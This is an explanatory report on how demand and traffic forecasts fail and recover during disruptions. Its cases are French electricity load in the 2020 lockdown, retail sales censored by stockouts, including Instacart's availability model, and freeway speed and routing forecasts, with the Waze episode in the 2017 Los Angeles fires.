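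**A variance reset** briefly lets the filter adapt quickly. On the day the lockdown begins, the forecaster raises P to a large value because the old multipliers may be badly wrong. With P at 81 in the same example, the gain is 0.9 and the estimate falls to 51 GW in one step. The third equation then brings P down again. If Q is negligible, the next gains are 0.47 and 0.32, so the estimate is roughly an average of the days since the break and settles without further intervention. In the French data, a Kalman filter's error in the first month was 3.66% without a reset and 2.73% with one.

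Obst and colleagues tried to improve forecasts for the first days of France's lockdown by transferring adjustments from Italy, which had locked down on March 9, about a week earlier. They fitted a similar model to Italian data, measured how its coefficients changed, scaled the changes by the ratio of French to Italian demand, and added them to the French model. On March 16 and 17, the root-mean-square error at 8 p.m. was 1,984 MW, compared with 2,674 MW for the Kalman filter with a reset and 3,005 MW for the standard model. The advantage soon disappeared as Italian demand recovered faster than French demand, and from mid-April the model with the Italian adjustment had about twice the error of the model that had not been updated since August.

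**Aggregation** takes a weighted average of all these models' forecasts and updates the weights as results come in. The table gives the MAPE of the main methods.

| Method | Sep 1 – Mar 15 | Mar 16 – Apr 15 | Apr 16 – Jun 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard additive model | 1.39% | 4.83% | 3.12% |
| Exponential forgetting | 1.26% | 3.94% | 1.97% |
| Kalman filter, no reset | 1.26% | 3.66% | 1.89% |
| Kalman filter with reset | – | 2.73% | 1.62% |
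| Italian adjustment only | – | 4.11% | 6.09% |
| Every day treated as a Saturday | 8.33% | 6.09% | 8.40% |
| Weighted mix without the Saturday model | 1.28% | 3.01% | 1.44% |
| Weighted mix with the Saturday model | 1.28% | 2.54% | 1.49% |

The Saturday model is the standard one with the calendar set to Saturday every day. By itself it was less accurate than the unchanged standard model. It forecast too little, probably because it applied the usual drop from Friday to Saturday every day, to a load that had already fallen. Yet adding it to the mix cut the error in the first month from 3.01% to 2.54%. The other models all tended to forecast too much at that stage, and an average of forecasts that are all too high is also too high. If demand is 50 GW, the adaptive models forecast 53 and the Saturday model forecasts 44, then two-thirds of the first plus one-third of the second is exactly 50.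 The weighting algorithm gives a model more weight when it improves the mix, so a poor model can get a large weight if its errors are in the opposite direction to the others'. Once the adaptive models had caught up, the Saturday model was no longer useful, and from mid-April the mix was slightly more accurate without it.

On these figures, relearning took about a month. Even the best method's error was nearly twice the normal level in the first four weeks, then fell close to normal.

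An operator in March 2020 would probably have done worse than this, because the study was retrospective. The researchers added the Saturday model because they could see that lockdown days looked like Saturdays. They used observed temperatures instead of weather forecasts, which removed a source of error that every real forecast has. The models also received the load from exactly one day earlier, but an operator who prepares tomorrow's forecast in the morning does not yet know today's afternoon and evening load. The researchers also set the reset date by hand. This is a small advantage in a national lockdown, since the government announces the date, but many disruptions begin without an announcement.

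### A live test

*State-Space Models Win the IEEE DataPort Competition on Post-covid Day-ahead Electricity Load* (De Vilmarest and Goude, 2021) describes a later test of two of the same researchers' methods under stricter conditions. The contest, held from January 18 to February 16, 2021, was to forecast the hourly load of an undisclosed place with an average demand of 1.1 GW. Entrants had data up to 8 a.m. each day and used weather forecasts to predict load for the whole of the next day, 16 to 40 hours ahead. The pair won with a mean absolute error of 10.84 MW, about 1% of average demand. This is good evidence that adaptive methods work in real time, but the models already had ten months of pandemic data, so it is little evidence of how they would perform in the first weeks of a shock.

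In their later comparison of methods on the same month, a filter reset only once did worse than no adaptation. An additive model without adaptation had an error of 22.7 MW, and a small neural network had 16.7 MW. Adding a Kalman filter that the researchers reset on March 1, 2020, and that then assumed no further change, raised these errors to 28.4 and 35.4 MW. Such a filter averages everything since its reset, including a summer and several changes in the rules, so it adapts more slowly each month. A newer method, VIKING, estimates from the data how fast the multipliers are changing, so nobody has to supply a reset date. It reduced the errors to 12.7 and 12.5 MW.

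The researchers also intervened during the contest by changing the mix of models every few days. On February 8, for example, they relied on a single model because it had been the best over the previous week and seemed to do well on Mondays. If they had kept their original procedure throughout, the error would have been 10.51 MW instead of 10.84 MW. They concluded that they should have trusted the automatic weighting.

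### Quick reaction or stability

Every method so far has a setting that controls how quickly old data lose their influence, and no single value suits all conditions. For example, an estimate might move by a fixed share k of each day's error. If demand jumps suddenly, the estimate still misses a fraction (1 − k)ⁿ of the jump after n days. In calm periods, daily noise with standard deviation σ makes the estimate fluctuate with standard deviation σ√(k / (2 − k)). When k is 0.5, the estimate misses only an eighth of the jump after three days, but its fluctuations are 58% as large as the daily noise. Lowering k to 0.1 reduces that figure to 23%, but the estimate then misses 73% of the jump after three days.

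Google faced this choice when it made Maps favour the most recent two to four weeks of traffic. Lau writes that historical patterns had been a reliable guide for most of the 13 years in which the service had provided traffic data. Relying on recent weeks is riskier because two weeks contain only two Tuesdays, so a crash or heavy rain on one of them could distort the expected Tuesday rush hour on a quiet road. Live speeds would correct some of that error for a driver already on the way, but less of it for someone planning tomorrow's trip. Lau doesn't report how accurate the predictions were before and after the change, so it is unclear how much it helped. In supply chains, favouring recent data can also turn a brief surge in sales into oversized orders.

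### Newer methods of adaptation

Research since 2025 has mostly tried to make large neural forecasters adapt quickly without becoming unstable, which *A Survey of Post-Training in Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) describes as the central trade-off. There are two main approaches. In online forecasting, the model keeps training as observations arrive. In test-time adaptation, as *Towards Principled Test-Time Adaptation for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) defines it, the trained forecaster stays frozen and only small modules attached to it change. The second approach resembles what EDF's researchers did with their frozen curves.

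Many forecasting models rescale each stretch of recent data to a standard mean and spread before making a forecast, then reverse the scaling. This handles a general fall in demand but not a change in the relation between Sunday's and Monday's demand. Zhao, Liu and Prakash (2025), in *Tackling Time-Series Forecasting Generalization via Mitigating Concept Drift*, point out that changed relations have had much less attention. *DBCM* (2026) describes one approach to them, a system called DynaME that broadly resembles the French mix of models. It selects among specialised models for recurring patterns and has a general one for new shifts.

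On standard benchmarks, the gains are modest. *Online time series prediction using feature adjustment* (2025) introduces ADAPT-Z, which adjusts the features inside a trained network. On a set of readings from electricity transformers, it reduced the error scores of two networks by between 5% and 8%. *TEFL* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2026) feeds a forecaster's own recent errors back into its next forecast. Across ten datasets, this typically reduced the mean absolute error by 5% to 10%, and by 13% to 19.5% on three datasets to which the researchers had added a growing shift. For sudden shocks, the reduction was 8% to 11%. But these shocks were artificial, with 30 of the same shape in each dataset, and the researchers retrained the models on the altered data, so the test was easier than a first lockdown would be.

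Adaptation can also make forecasts worse. Han, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Premise Is the Problem*, attached a Kalman filter to three time-series foundation models, including Chronos-2 and TimesFM 2.5, and ran them on five public data streams. When the filter received the true values immediately, which is impossible in practice, it improved forecasts for 12 of the 15 combinations of model and stream. Each forecast covered 96 steps, so in real use the full set of true values arrives 96 steps late. Under two realistic setups for this delay, the adapted model did worse than the frozen one in 29 of 30 tests. The median squared error was 34% higher in one setup and 60% higher in the other.

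After a lasting shift, the same filter's error was between 16% and 73% of the frozen model's on every stream except weather, even with delayed feedback. It did harm in ordinary conditions, so an operator would want to switch it on only after such a shift.

Switching automatically is also risky. Han and colleagues gave the filter an alarm that reset its uncertainty whenever the data seemed to have changed, much as the French researchers did by hand on the first day of lockdown. In the weather data, a disturbance lasting three time steps set off the alarm. With immediate feedback, the reset made the errors of two of the three models grow uncontrollably in every run. Removing the reset prevented most of the damage. A large reset makes the filter rely heavily on the next few observations, which helps on the first day of a lockdown but badly damages the forecasts if those observations are a glitch.

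This result comes from one adapter, so it doesn't show that the whole approach fails. In the same study, a different correction method, ORCA, improved on the frozen model in all 12 combinations outside the weather stream. But *Severe but Harmless* (2026) cites earlier work in which continual adaptation also did worse than leaving the model alone.

### When normal demand returns

A model that adapts to demand during a lockdown has to adapt again when the lockdown ends. Zimmermann and Ziel (2024) encountered this problem in *Efficient mid-term forecasting of hourly electricity load using generalized additive models*, which forecasts load up to a year ahead for 24 European countries. Their model tracks the slowly changing level of demand and assumes that the latest level will persist. This assumption is sensible for economic growth or a lasting loss of industry, but in spring 2020 it led the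 model to treat the lockdown drop as permanent. Demand rebounded soon after the restrictions ended, so forecasts made during the lockdown were too low for much of the following year.

One solution is to leave the level out of the model. Over the whole study, this reduced the average error for France from 3.76 to 3.53 GW but raised it for Germany from 2.32 to 2.40 GW. Zimmermann and Ziel argue against it because the level of demand does shift permanently at other times. They preferred to keep the lockdown data and add a marker for weeks with a lockdown. The model then attributed a drop of 5.6 GW in France and 3.3 GW in Germany to the marker instead of to the underlying level. The error fell to 3.60 GW in France, still above the version with no level, and to 2.29 GW in Germany, the lowest of the three versions.

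The marker relied on hindsight because it included the end date of each lockdown, which an operator in April 2020 would have had to guess. Labelling a disruption is easier once it is over. Unlike deleting the data, labelling lets the model keep an estimate of a lockdown's effect in case there is another. That estimate may not transfer well, though, because people behaved differently in later lockdowns.

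Even one unusual day can distort later forecasts if it stays in the record unlabelled. During the forecasting contest, de Vilmarest and Goude noticed that demand on February 5 had been unusually low in each of the previous three years, perhaps because of a local holiday, and they lowered their forecast for that day by up to about 4%. Their models also used the load from seven days earlier as an input, which would have carried the dip over to February 12, so they replaced the recorded load with an estimate of a normal day's load. They could do this because the meters had recorded what people actually used, whereas a shop's sales records during a shortage don't show how much customers wanted to buy.

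## Why do retail forecasts go wrong during and after shortages?

A shop can't sell more than it has, so its recorded sales are the smaller of demand and stock:

sales = min(demand, stock).

If customers want 150 loaves and the shop has 100, the till records 100 sales. A model that treats sales as demand then forecasts 100 for the next similar day, which is a third too low. Forecasters call the missing 50 loaves censored demand, meaning demand that sales records miss because the item ran out. The usual error measures don't reveal the problem, because if the shop stocks 100 loaves again and sells them all, the forecast appears to be exactly right.

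The error can also grow. Suppose the shop orders whatever the model forecasts, and each new forecast is the average of the last forecast and the latest sales. With 100 loaves in stock, a quiet day with demand of 90 lowers the next forecast to 95. If demand is then 150, the shop sells only its 95 loaves and the forecast stays at 95. Busy days can't reverse the drop because the shop never stocks more than the forecast. In *Censored Data Forecasting*, Pedregal and Trapero (2024) produced this downward spiral in a year-long simulation, even though the simulated shop kept some safety stock. They point out that a real manager would step in long before stock fell so far.

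### How much demand goes unrecorded

Most public sales records don't show when an item was out of stock, which makes censored demand hard to study. *FreshRetailNet-50K* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2025) is an exception, with hourly sales and stock levels for perishable food from 898 stores in 18 Chinese cities. After the stores restock at about 6 a.m., fewer than 2% of items are unavailable, but by 8 p.m. 26% are. Stockouts are also more common when discounts are deeper and when it rains, probably because more people order online in the rain. Sales records therefore understate demand most when demand is unusually high.

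The researchers trained a neural network on raw sales data and used it to forecast demand a week ahead. Its forecasts were 7.4% too low overall and 11.5% too low for fast-selling items. These figures cover only periods without stockouts, because true demand is unknown in the others. The forecasts were probably even further below demand during stockouts.

They then used a second network to estimate demand in the sold-out hours from the daily sales pattern, discounts and weather, and retrained the forecasting model on the completed records. The total absolute error fell from 31.8% to 29.0% of sales, and the forecasts went from 7.4% too low to 2.6% too high. The error fell most for fast sellers, from 28.0% to 23.0%. For slow sellers the error hardly changed, but the forecasts went from 1.7% too low to 7.8% too high. An hour without sales is normal for a slow seller, so it is hard to tell how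 much demand a stockout hid.

Filling in missing demand is itself a prediction, and some methods do it badly. When Wang, Gu and colleagues hid known sales and used several neural networks to reconstruct them, the best had almost no bias, while another underestimated the hidden sales by 60%.

### Estimating demand on a sold-out day

The simplest correction scales up sales to account for the hours an item was out of stock. *Measuring and Teaching Language Model Agents to Act on Delayed Consequences* (2026) gives an example from a language model running a simulated shop. The shop sold 7,469 grams of potatoes in a 16-hour day but had none for two of those hours, so the model multiplied by 16/14 and estimated demand at 8,534 grams. This works if demand is steady through the day. In the Chinese stores, weekday sales peak at 9 a.m. and 4 p.m., so a two-hour stockout during a peak misses more sales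 than a store makes in two average hours. The correction also fails when an item is missing all day, as potatoes were in the simulated shop the day before, because there are no sales to scale up.

Deleting sold-out days from the sales data can make the forecast worse than leaving them in. If demand is 80 units on half of all days and 150 on the other half, average demand is 115. A shop that stocks 100 units a day sells 80 on the low-demand days and 100 on the others, for an average of 90. Deleting the sold-out days leaves only the days with demand of 80, so the forecast falls from 90 to 80, even further below average demand.

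A censored likelihood keeps the sold-out days and uses what they do reveal, which is that demand was at least as large as the stock. A likelihood measures how probable the records would be under a given assumption about demand, and the model picks the assumption that makes it highest:

likelihood = product of f(sales) over days with stock left × product of P(demand ≥ stock) over sold-out days.

Here f(sales) is the probability, or for continuous quantities the probability density, of demand exactly equal to the recorded sales.

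For example, a shop starts each of four days with 100 loaves. It sells 85 on one day and sells out on the other three, so average sales are about 96. If daily demand is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 30, the maximum-likelihood estimate of mean demand is about 121. With a mean of 96, the chance of selling out on any given day would be only 45%, so three sold-out days in four would be a little surprising. A mean of 121 raises that chance to 76%, while a still higher mean would make the day with 85 sales too unlikely.

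Economists call this a Tobit model. *Tobit Exponential Smoothing* (Pedregal, Trapero and Holgado, 2024) adds it to exponential smoothing, a common business forecasting method that keeps a running average and gives recent data more weight. In the year-long simulation, Pedregal and Trapero found that Tobit forecasts had smaller errors and less bias than standard ones, whether the shop aimed to meet all demand on 80% of days or on 99%. A version that used hourly sales did even better.

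The method fails when stockouts are long. If the shop in the example had sold out on all four days, a higher mean would always make the records more probable, and the estimate would rise without limit. A day that begins with an empty shelf has no effect on the estimate, because demand is certain to be at least zero and the day multiplies the likelihood by 1. After a month of empty shelves, the forecast depends entirely on older data and on the assumed shape of demand. An earlier correction, published by Steven Nahmias in 1994, has a similar weakness. According to Pedregal, Trapero and Holgado (2022), it assumes a constant stock limit and works reasonably well when that limit is above average demand, which is rarely true in a serious shortage.

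### Customers who buy something else

Censoring makes the forecast for the missing product too low, but it can also make forecasts for other products too high. Suppose 100 customers want white bread and 80 want brown. The shop has only 60 white loaves, and half of the 40 disappointed customers buy brown instead, so it records sales of 60 white and 100 brown. If an analyst correctly raises the estimate of white demand to 100 but leaves brown at 100, the forecast totals 200 loaves for 180 customers, and the shop will have too much brown bread when white returns.

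Both forecasts are hard to correct if the shop counts stock only when it refills the shelves, because nobody knows when each product ran out. Wang, Jiang and Chen (2026), in *Demand Estimation with Unobserved Stockout Substitution*, give an example with three products and eight customers in which 1,680 different sequences of choices fit the same records. Earlier exact methods could handle only two or three stockouts per period. Their method replaces the list of sequences with a single integral and estimated demand for 2,000 products over 2,000 periods in under ten minutes.

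The method assumes that when a product runs out, its customers divide among the remaining choices, including buying nothing, in proportion to how popular those choices already are. This is mathematically convenient but often unrealistic, since someone who can't find oat milk is more likely to buy soya milk than a popular brand of cola.

### Instacart in 2020

Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, sends workers to collect orders from supermarkets it doesn't own, so it uses a model to predict whether each item will be on the shelf. The model forecasts supply rather than demand, but panic buying still made it much less accurate. Vanian (2020), in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic*, reported that the company's accuracy measure for these predictions fell from 93% to 61% after mid-March 2020. Order volume at that time was up 500% on the year before,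 according to Instacart's *Building an Essential Service During a Pandemic*.

Instacart had trained the model on several weeks of shoppers' reports of items found and not found. It cut that period to at most ten days, updated its predictions every hour instead of every three hours, and retuned the model's settings. By June, accuracy was back to about 85%. The company made these changes together, and shops were also restocking, so the recovery doesn't show how much the shorter data window helped.

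Staff could also act without retraining the model. Instacart shows customers an item only if its predicted chance of being in the shop exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 70%, but in a shortage shoppers find items with that score only half the time. Raising the threshold to 85% immediately removes many doubtful items. Instacart says its models reacted slowly to abrupt changes because they needed many new observations, and adjusting thresholds for particular retailers, places or product categories gave the models time to catch up. But a higher threshold also hides some items that are on the shelf. A hidden item may stay hidden too long, because nobody orders it and so no shopper reports that it is back.

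The same problem returned on a smaller scale during floods in New York and shortages of baby formula and tampons, when more customers cancelled orders because items were out of stock. Instacart later rebuilt the model in three parts. One estimates an item's usual availability from 7 to 180 days of data, another estimates how far availability over the past half-day to 30 days has departed from that level, and the third uses the most recent observation. A shortage can therefore change today's prediction without replacing the model's estimate of normal availability. Instacart reports that the new model performs better than the old one but doesn't give accuracy figures for a shortage.

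### After panic buying

Forecasts can be too high once panic buying ends. Suppose households normally buy 100 packs of toilet paper a week from a shop, then buy 300 a week for two weeks. They now have 400 spare packs but use no more than before, so they buy only 50 a week for the next eight weeks.

A model that averages the last four weeks would forecast (100 + 100 + 300 + 300) / 4 = 200 packs for the first week after the panic, four times what the shop will sell. If the shop stocks to the forecast, it has 150 packs left over. By the end of the slow period, the model forecasts 50 packs, half what customers want when normal buying resumes. A seasonal model could also wrongly forecast another surge for the same fortnight a year later.

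Even for ordinary promotions, a model may not learn that people who stock up buy less afterwards. Iyer and Dabbeeru (2026), in *Forecasting Retail Sales at Every Grain*, trained a neural network to track each item's sales under planned prices and promotions. They then added an imaginary promotion and a 20% price cut to one period. The forecast for the following period rose too on six of the eight datasets where they could measure the effect.

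Correcting for censored demand can make this problem worse unless the analyst also marks the extra demand as temporary. For example, customers might want 500 packs a week during a panic in March, but the shop sells only 300 because it runs out. The correction rightly raises the March figure to 500, but a model that treats March as normal will then order even more for April than it would have using the uncorrected figure.

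Published accounts of forecast failures seldom give the size of the error. The newsletter article *New Behaviors Derail Old Training* reports that a rise in bulk orders in 2020 broke the predictive inventory system of a client of Pactera Edge, a consulting firm, but it gives no figures. It also reports that Amazon's recommender seemed to favour products that other sellers would ship themselves, because Amazon's own distribution network was under strain. Such a change shifts sales between products even if customers' preferences stay the same, so it could mislead a demand model trained on those sales.

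### Flagging, down-weighting and modelling

**Flagging** an abnormal period means marking it in the data, as Zimmermann and Ziel did for lockdown weeks. In the toilet-paper example, the model could learn that the flag adds 200 packs a week. When the flag is off, its forecast returns to 100. The eight slow weeks need a separate flag.

A flag can also mark a change in how customers respond to discounts, which may stop attracting them during a shortage. A model with a single fixed discount effect would miss this. Bain & Company recommends using an adaptive model to find when such relationships changed, then adding flags for those dates to the business's existing, more stable model. The firm reports that this improved forecasts, though its worked example is about unemployment claims rather than retail sales.

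**Down-weighting** keeps the unusual weeks but reduces their influence. If the two panic weeks count for a tenth as much as normal ones, the four-week average falls from 200 to 118 packs. This compromise is useful when nobody knows how much of a rise will last. If people now work from home and use more toilet paper there, ignoring the surge entirely would make the forecast too low. Instacart did the reverse when it dropped older data, because it needed to predict conditions during the disruption rather than after it.

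**Modelling** the disruption means estimating its effect separately from normal sales. *Forecasting Sales Profiles of Products in an Exceptional Context* (Sleiman, Mazyad and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that does this for new fashion items, which have no sales history. The system predicts a normal sales pattern from an item's attributes, then corrects it with a model of the pandemic's effect on sales. An analyst can remove the correction when the crisis ends, but can't estimate it until some crisis sales have been recorded.

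### Did machine learning do better than simple methods?

Consultants and researchers have made opposite claims about how well machine learning forecast demand during the pandemic. Oliver Wyman's *Machine Learning Has Revolutionized Forecasting During COVID-19* reports that machine learning improved forecast accuracy over statistical systems by about 15% before the pandemic and about 40% after it began. *Forecasting hourly foodservice sales during geopolitical and economical disruption* assumes that machine learning performs poorly when customer demand is volatile, and favours statistical models trained on shorter, more uniform periods.

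In a crisis, a machine-learning system's forecasts could get much worse even as its advantage over a statistical system grows. Suppose the statistical system's error rises from 20% to 50%, while the machine-learning system's error rises from 17% to 30%. The machine-learning system's error was 15% lower than the statistical system's before the crisis and is 40% lower during it.

Oliver Wyman's figures come from its own client projects, and the firm doesn't say which statistical methods it used for comparison. In one distribution company, the old system took nearly twelve months to reflect a change and the new one took two months. The long delay suggests the company rarely updated its old forecasts, so more frequent updates might account for much of the gain. The firm also reports that machine learning needs three or four weeks of data to detect a change in retail demand. Exponential smoothing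 can be just as fast. If the forecast moves 30% of the way towards each week's sales, it covers 76% of a sudden change in four weeks. Oliver Wyman acknowledges that neither approach could produce reliable forecasts at the very start of the pandemic.

Published studies of the period don't settle the question. *Comparison Analysis of Facebook's Prophet, Amazon's DeepAR+ and CNN-QR Algorithms* (2021) found almost no change in forecast accuracy for a Bosnian distributor's most popular items during the first 12 months of Covid-19. That is good evidence that some businesses had little trouble, but popular items are the easiest to forecast, and a full-year figure can hide several very bad weeks. *Machine learning-based sales forecasting during crises* found that gradient boosting, CatBoost and a neural network did well at a Turkish clothing retailer. LightGBM, which is tree-based like the first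 two, was among the weaker methods, perhaps because the dataset was small.

The type of machine learning probably matters as much as the choice between machine learning and statistics. *Can Machine Learning Catch the COVID-19 Recession?* (Goulet Coulombe, Marcellino and Stevanović, 2021) found flexible methods the most promising for forecasting the British economy during the pandemic. But ordinary decision trees have trouble extrapolating to a sudden tripling of sales, just as they do to record cold, unless the forecaster adds a linear part.

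With normal supply, the evidence for tree-based methods is stronger. *Comparative Analysis of Modern Machine Learning Models for Retail Sales Forecasting* (Hobor, Brčić and colleagues, 2025) tested sales forecasts for hygiene products in 446 shops in Southeast Europe, excluding products that were out of stock. XGBoost had a root-mean-square error of 4.8 units, compared with 12.0 for a plain average and 26.0 for a version of exponential smoothing. The tree-based methods had an advantage over the neural networks, though, because they predicted one day ahead from the latest sales, while the networks predicted all 182 days at once. The networks did no better when they also received regular updates.

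### Foundation models on retail sales

Time-series foundation models have so far done worse than well-tuned tree-based models on M5, the best-known retail benchmark, which contains Walmart sales from 2011 to 2016. Its score measures forecast error relative to the typical day-to-day change in sales, with more weight on products with higher revenue, and lower is better. Yang and colleagues report 0.523 for the competition's winning entry, which used the tree-based model LightGBM, compared with 0.971 for the foundation model TEMPO and 2.436 for Chronos, another foundation model. Combining LightGBM with a neural network gave the best score, 0.499.

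Iyer and Dabbeeru ran a broader comparison in 2026, using the same kind of score. The table shows four of their nine datasets. TimesFM and Chronos-Bolt were not trained on the retailers' own data.

| Dataset | LightGBM | TimesFM 2.5 | TimesFM 2.5 with planned promotions and events | Chronos-Bolt | Seasonal naive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walmart (M5) | 0.697 | 0.964 | 0.982 | 1.184 | 1.146 |
| Favorita, groceries in Ecuador | 0.448 | 0.518 | 0.501 | 0.595 | 0.662 |
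| Breakfast products, US | 0.494 | 0.691 | 0.482 | 0.722 | 1.038 |
| Cheese, Chicago | 0.532 | 0.727 | 0.612 | 0.765 | 1.187 |

TimesFM beat the seasonal-naive forecast on all four, and when given the retailer's plans, it was slightly better than LightGBM on breakfast products. Averaging LightGBM with the researchers' own neural network gave lower errors than anything in the table. Extra information didn't always help. Timestral, a model Mistral released in October 2026, scored 13.9 on painkillers with the promotion plan, compared with 1.4 for the seasonal-naive forecast.

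One reason for poor scores on M5 may be that many items sell on fewer than half of all days. The median forecast for such an item is zero, and thousands of such forecasts add up to a total far below actual sales. Iyer and Dabbeeru used TimesFM's mean forecast for this reason. The Chronos results in the 2025 study fit this explanation, with a score of 0.945 for single items in single shops and 3.193 for total sales.

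Tree models have their own weakness in forecasting products they weren't trained on, which could matter in a shortage, when a retailer may bring in replacements. When Iyer and Dabbeeru kept a fifth of the items out of training, LightGBM's forecasts for those items were only 66% to 93% of actual sales, even though its inputs included their recent sales. Most of the shortfall came from the item label, which wasn't in the training data for those items. Without the label, the forecasts were 85% to 105% of actual sales, but accuracy fell on the items that the model had trained on.

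All the data in the 2026 comparison end by 2017, so they cover neither the pandemic nor the shortages that followed. M5 and Favorita also don't record when items were out of stock, and the benchmarks treat sales as demand. If customers wanted 150 loaves but the shop had only 100 to sell, a forecast of 100 gets a perfect score and a forecast of 150 counts as 50% too high.

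## What happens to navigation when traffic breaks down or roads close?

Traffic forecasters rarely have the retailer's problem of missing records, because freeway sensors measure speeds every few minutes whether the road is clear or jammed. But their models still do badly just before a jam forms or clears, when a forecast would be most useful. Live speeds are enough to plan a short trip if traffic has been steady for an hour, but at 6:45 on a weekday morning, as the road fills up, a driver needs to know whether traffic will still be moving in half an hour.

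### Forecasts at the edge of a jam

Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Do Time Series Foundation Model Benchmarks Hide Regime-Dependent Failures?*, tested three time-series foundation models (Chronos-T5, Chronos-Bolt and Moirai) without further training on freeway speeds from Los Angeles in 2012 and the San Francisco Bay Area in 2017. In each region, they drew three random sets of 30 sensors from the 50 that most often recorded speeds below 25 mph. Each model used 14 hours of speeds from one sensor to forecast up to an hour ahead.

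The researchers then sorted the forecast periods into three regimes. In free flow, the speed stayed above 55 mph, and in congestion it stayed below 25 mph. They called everything else a transition.

For forecasts an hour ahead in the Bay Area, the models' mean absolute error was about 3 mph overall, little more than 1 mph in free flow, and about 11 mph in transitions. These figures imply that transitions made up less than a fifth of the test periods, which limited their effect on the average. In Los Angeles, the errors were around 6 mph overall and nearly 10 mph in transitions.

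The 90% prediction intervals also failed during transitions. Their coverage was close to 90% in free flow, but in Bay Area transitions it was 72% for Moirai, 65% for Chronos-T5 and 55% for Chronos-Bolt.

When a road is close to jamming, traffic will probably either hold its speed or slow sharply. Speeds at a congestion-prone sensor cluster around 18 mph and 65 mph, with few readings between 30 and 40. But the models centred their prediction intervals somewhere between 30 and 45 mph, which traffic passes through and seldom holds. A forecast of 40 mph would be wrong by more than 20 mph whether traffic stayed near 65 mph or slowed to about 18 mph.

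For comparison, Wang and colleagues built a simple lookup that finds past occasions when a sensor recorded the same current speed, then samples the speeds that followed. In transitions, its errors were about as large as the foundation models', because no one can tell from the history which way traffic will go this time. But the samples include both fast and slow outcomes, so its intervals covered 82% of transitions in both regions. Across all conditions, the lookup's error was 12.9 mph in Los Angeles, far worse than the foundation models', but 3.1 mph in the Bay Area, practically the same as theirs. Wang and colleagues' description of the lookup as far less accurate overall is therefore true only in Los Angeles.

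They also tried four repairs that leave the model itself alone. The table shows the coverage of 90% intervals in transitions, an hour ahead.

| Region | Model | No repair | Widening, one rule for all regimes | Widening, separate rule per regime | Past outcomes mixed in | Mixed in, then widened |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | Chronos-T5 | 68.2% | 71.3% | 70.7% | 78.3% | 81.9% |
| Los Angeles | Chronos-Bolt | 68.6% | 69.7% | 70.2% | 78.7% | 80.3% |
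| Los Angeles | Moirai | 80.3% | 80.9% | 81.6% | 84.1% | 84.5% |
| Bay Area | Chronos-T5 | 65.0% | 65.5% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 77.2% |
| Bay Area | Chronos-Bolt | 54.9% | 56.1% | 57.5% | 71.2% | 73.6% |
| Bay Area | Moirai | 71.6% | 72.1% | 74.3% | 74.2% | 74.9% |

The widening rules stretch the intervals after recent misses. A single rule did little because the many successes in free flow offset the misses in transitions. Separate rules helped slightly more, but widening works poorly when the interval is in the wrong place. For example, adding 10 mph to each end of a 30 to 45 mph interval gives 20 to 55, which still misses both 18 and 65. An interval wide enough to include both would cover nearly every speed the sensor records.

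Mixing in past outcomes worked better. This method replaces some of the model's 100 sampled forecasts with speeds from the sensor's own history, and replaces more when that history shows a real chance of a change of regime. In the Bay Area, it raised Chronos-Bolt's coverage by 16 percentage points but did no better for Moirai than the separate widening rules. It also made the intervals 50% to 80% wider, and none of the repairs reached 90% coverage.

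Part of that shortfall arises because the researchers assign each period to a regime by the speeds that actually occurred, which nobody knows in advance. If a jam forms on one morning in ten, an interval that includes only fast speeds would be right on 90% of mornings, as intended, but would miss every jam. So 90% is too strict a target for transitions alone. The lookup's 82% is probably a fairer one, and Chronos-Bolt's 55% is still far below it.

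The three models are older than Chronos-2 and TimesFM-3, and each forecast used a single sensor, so a model had no data on a queue growing further down the road. The study covers everyday freeway congestion and doesn't test closures or storms. Commercial services can use data from connected roads. Lau writes that Google Maps uses a graph neural network, a type of model that can share information between connected stretches of road, and that its predicted arrival times were accurate for over 97% of trips even before Google added the network. He doesn't define "accurate" or give a separate figure for trips that ran into a new jam.

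### From speed to route

A forecast that averages two possible outcomes can also lead to the wrong route. Suppose a 4-mile stretch of freeway takes 4 minutes at 60 mph and 16 minutes at 15 mph, and the two speeds are equally likely. The average time is 10 minutes. But the average speed is 37.5 mph, and 4 miles at that speed take only 6.4 minutes. If another road always takes 8 minutes, a program that plans with the average speed will choose the freeway, although the other road is 2 minutes faster on average.

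The error arises because time is distance divided by speed, so a slow trip adds more minutes than a fast one saves. If p is the chance of a collapse,

average time = 4 + 12p minutes

time at the average speed = 240 / (60 − 45p) minutes.

The first exceeds 8 minutes when p is above one-third, and the second only when p is above two-thirds. Between those values, the program keeps sending drivers onto the freeway even though the other road is the better choice.

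A model that directly predicts the average travel time avoids this mistake. But no trip would actually take the 10 minutes it forecasts, which matters to anyone with a deadline. A driver with 12 minutes to catch a train should take the road that reliably takes 8 minutes, while a driver with 5 minutes can only make it by risking the freeway.

### Accidents and closures as inputs

According to *Towards Resilient Transportation* (2025), existing forecasting methods handle regular rush-hour patterns well but struggle with the sudden speed drops after a crash. The paper introduces ConFormer, a model that takes accident information as an input and models how the effects spread along connected roads. *Incident-Guided Spatiotemporal Traffic Forecasting* (2026) describes an incident's type, location and duration as useful inputs, and notes that existing models may have trouble representing how a disruption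 spreads and then fades.

A closure is harder still, because it changes the road network as well as the traffic on it. *Metalearning traffic assignment for network disruptions with graph convolutional neural networks* (Agriesti, 2026) describes a model that estimates the flow on each road from a table of the number of trips between each pair of places. The model is trained by meta-learning, which prepares it to adapt quickly to new cases, so it doesn't need training data for every possible closure. On closures and trip tables it had not seen, it explained about 85% of the variation in flow (an R² of 0.85). That is useful for planning diversions, but the estimates could still be far off on particular roads.

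All three approaches require someone to record the crash or closure first. In the best-known navigation failures, that step appears to have failed more often than the forecast.

### The 2017 Los Angeles fires

On December 6, 2017, the Skirball fire shut part of Interstate 405, a major Los Angeles freeway, and thousands of drivers looked for a detour through the hills. Some wrote on Twitter that navigation apps were steering them towards the flames, according to Carrier Management (2017). Police warned drivers to be cautious with the apps near the fires.

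The most specific account comes from a USA Today article that KARE 11 (2017) republished. With the freeway closed, the reporter used Waze, a navigation app that Google owns, to find another way to the Getty Center museum. The suggested route turned onto Bellagio Road in Bel Air, where a police officer was stopping cars because the road led into the fire zone. The app showed neither the closure nor the fire. Waze said it would normally have marked such neighbourhoods as off limits within an hour or two. By the next day it had marked between 110 and 150 road segments as closed.

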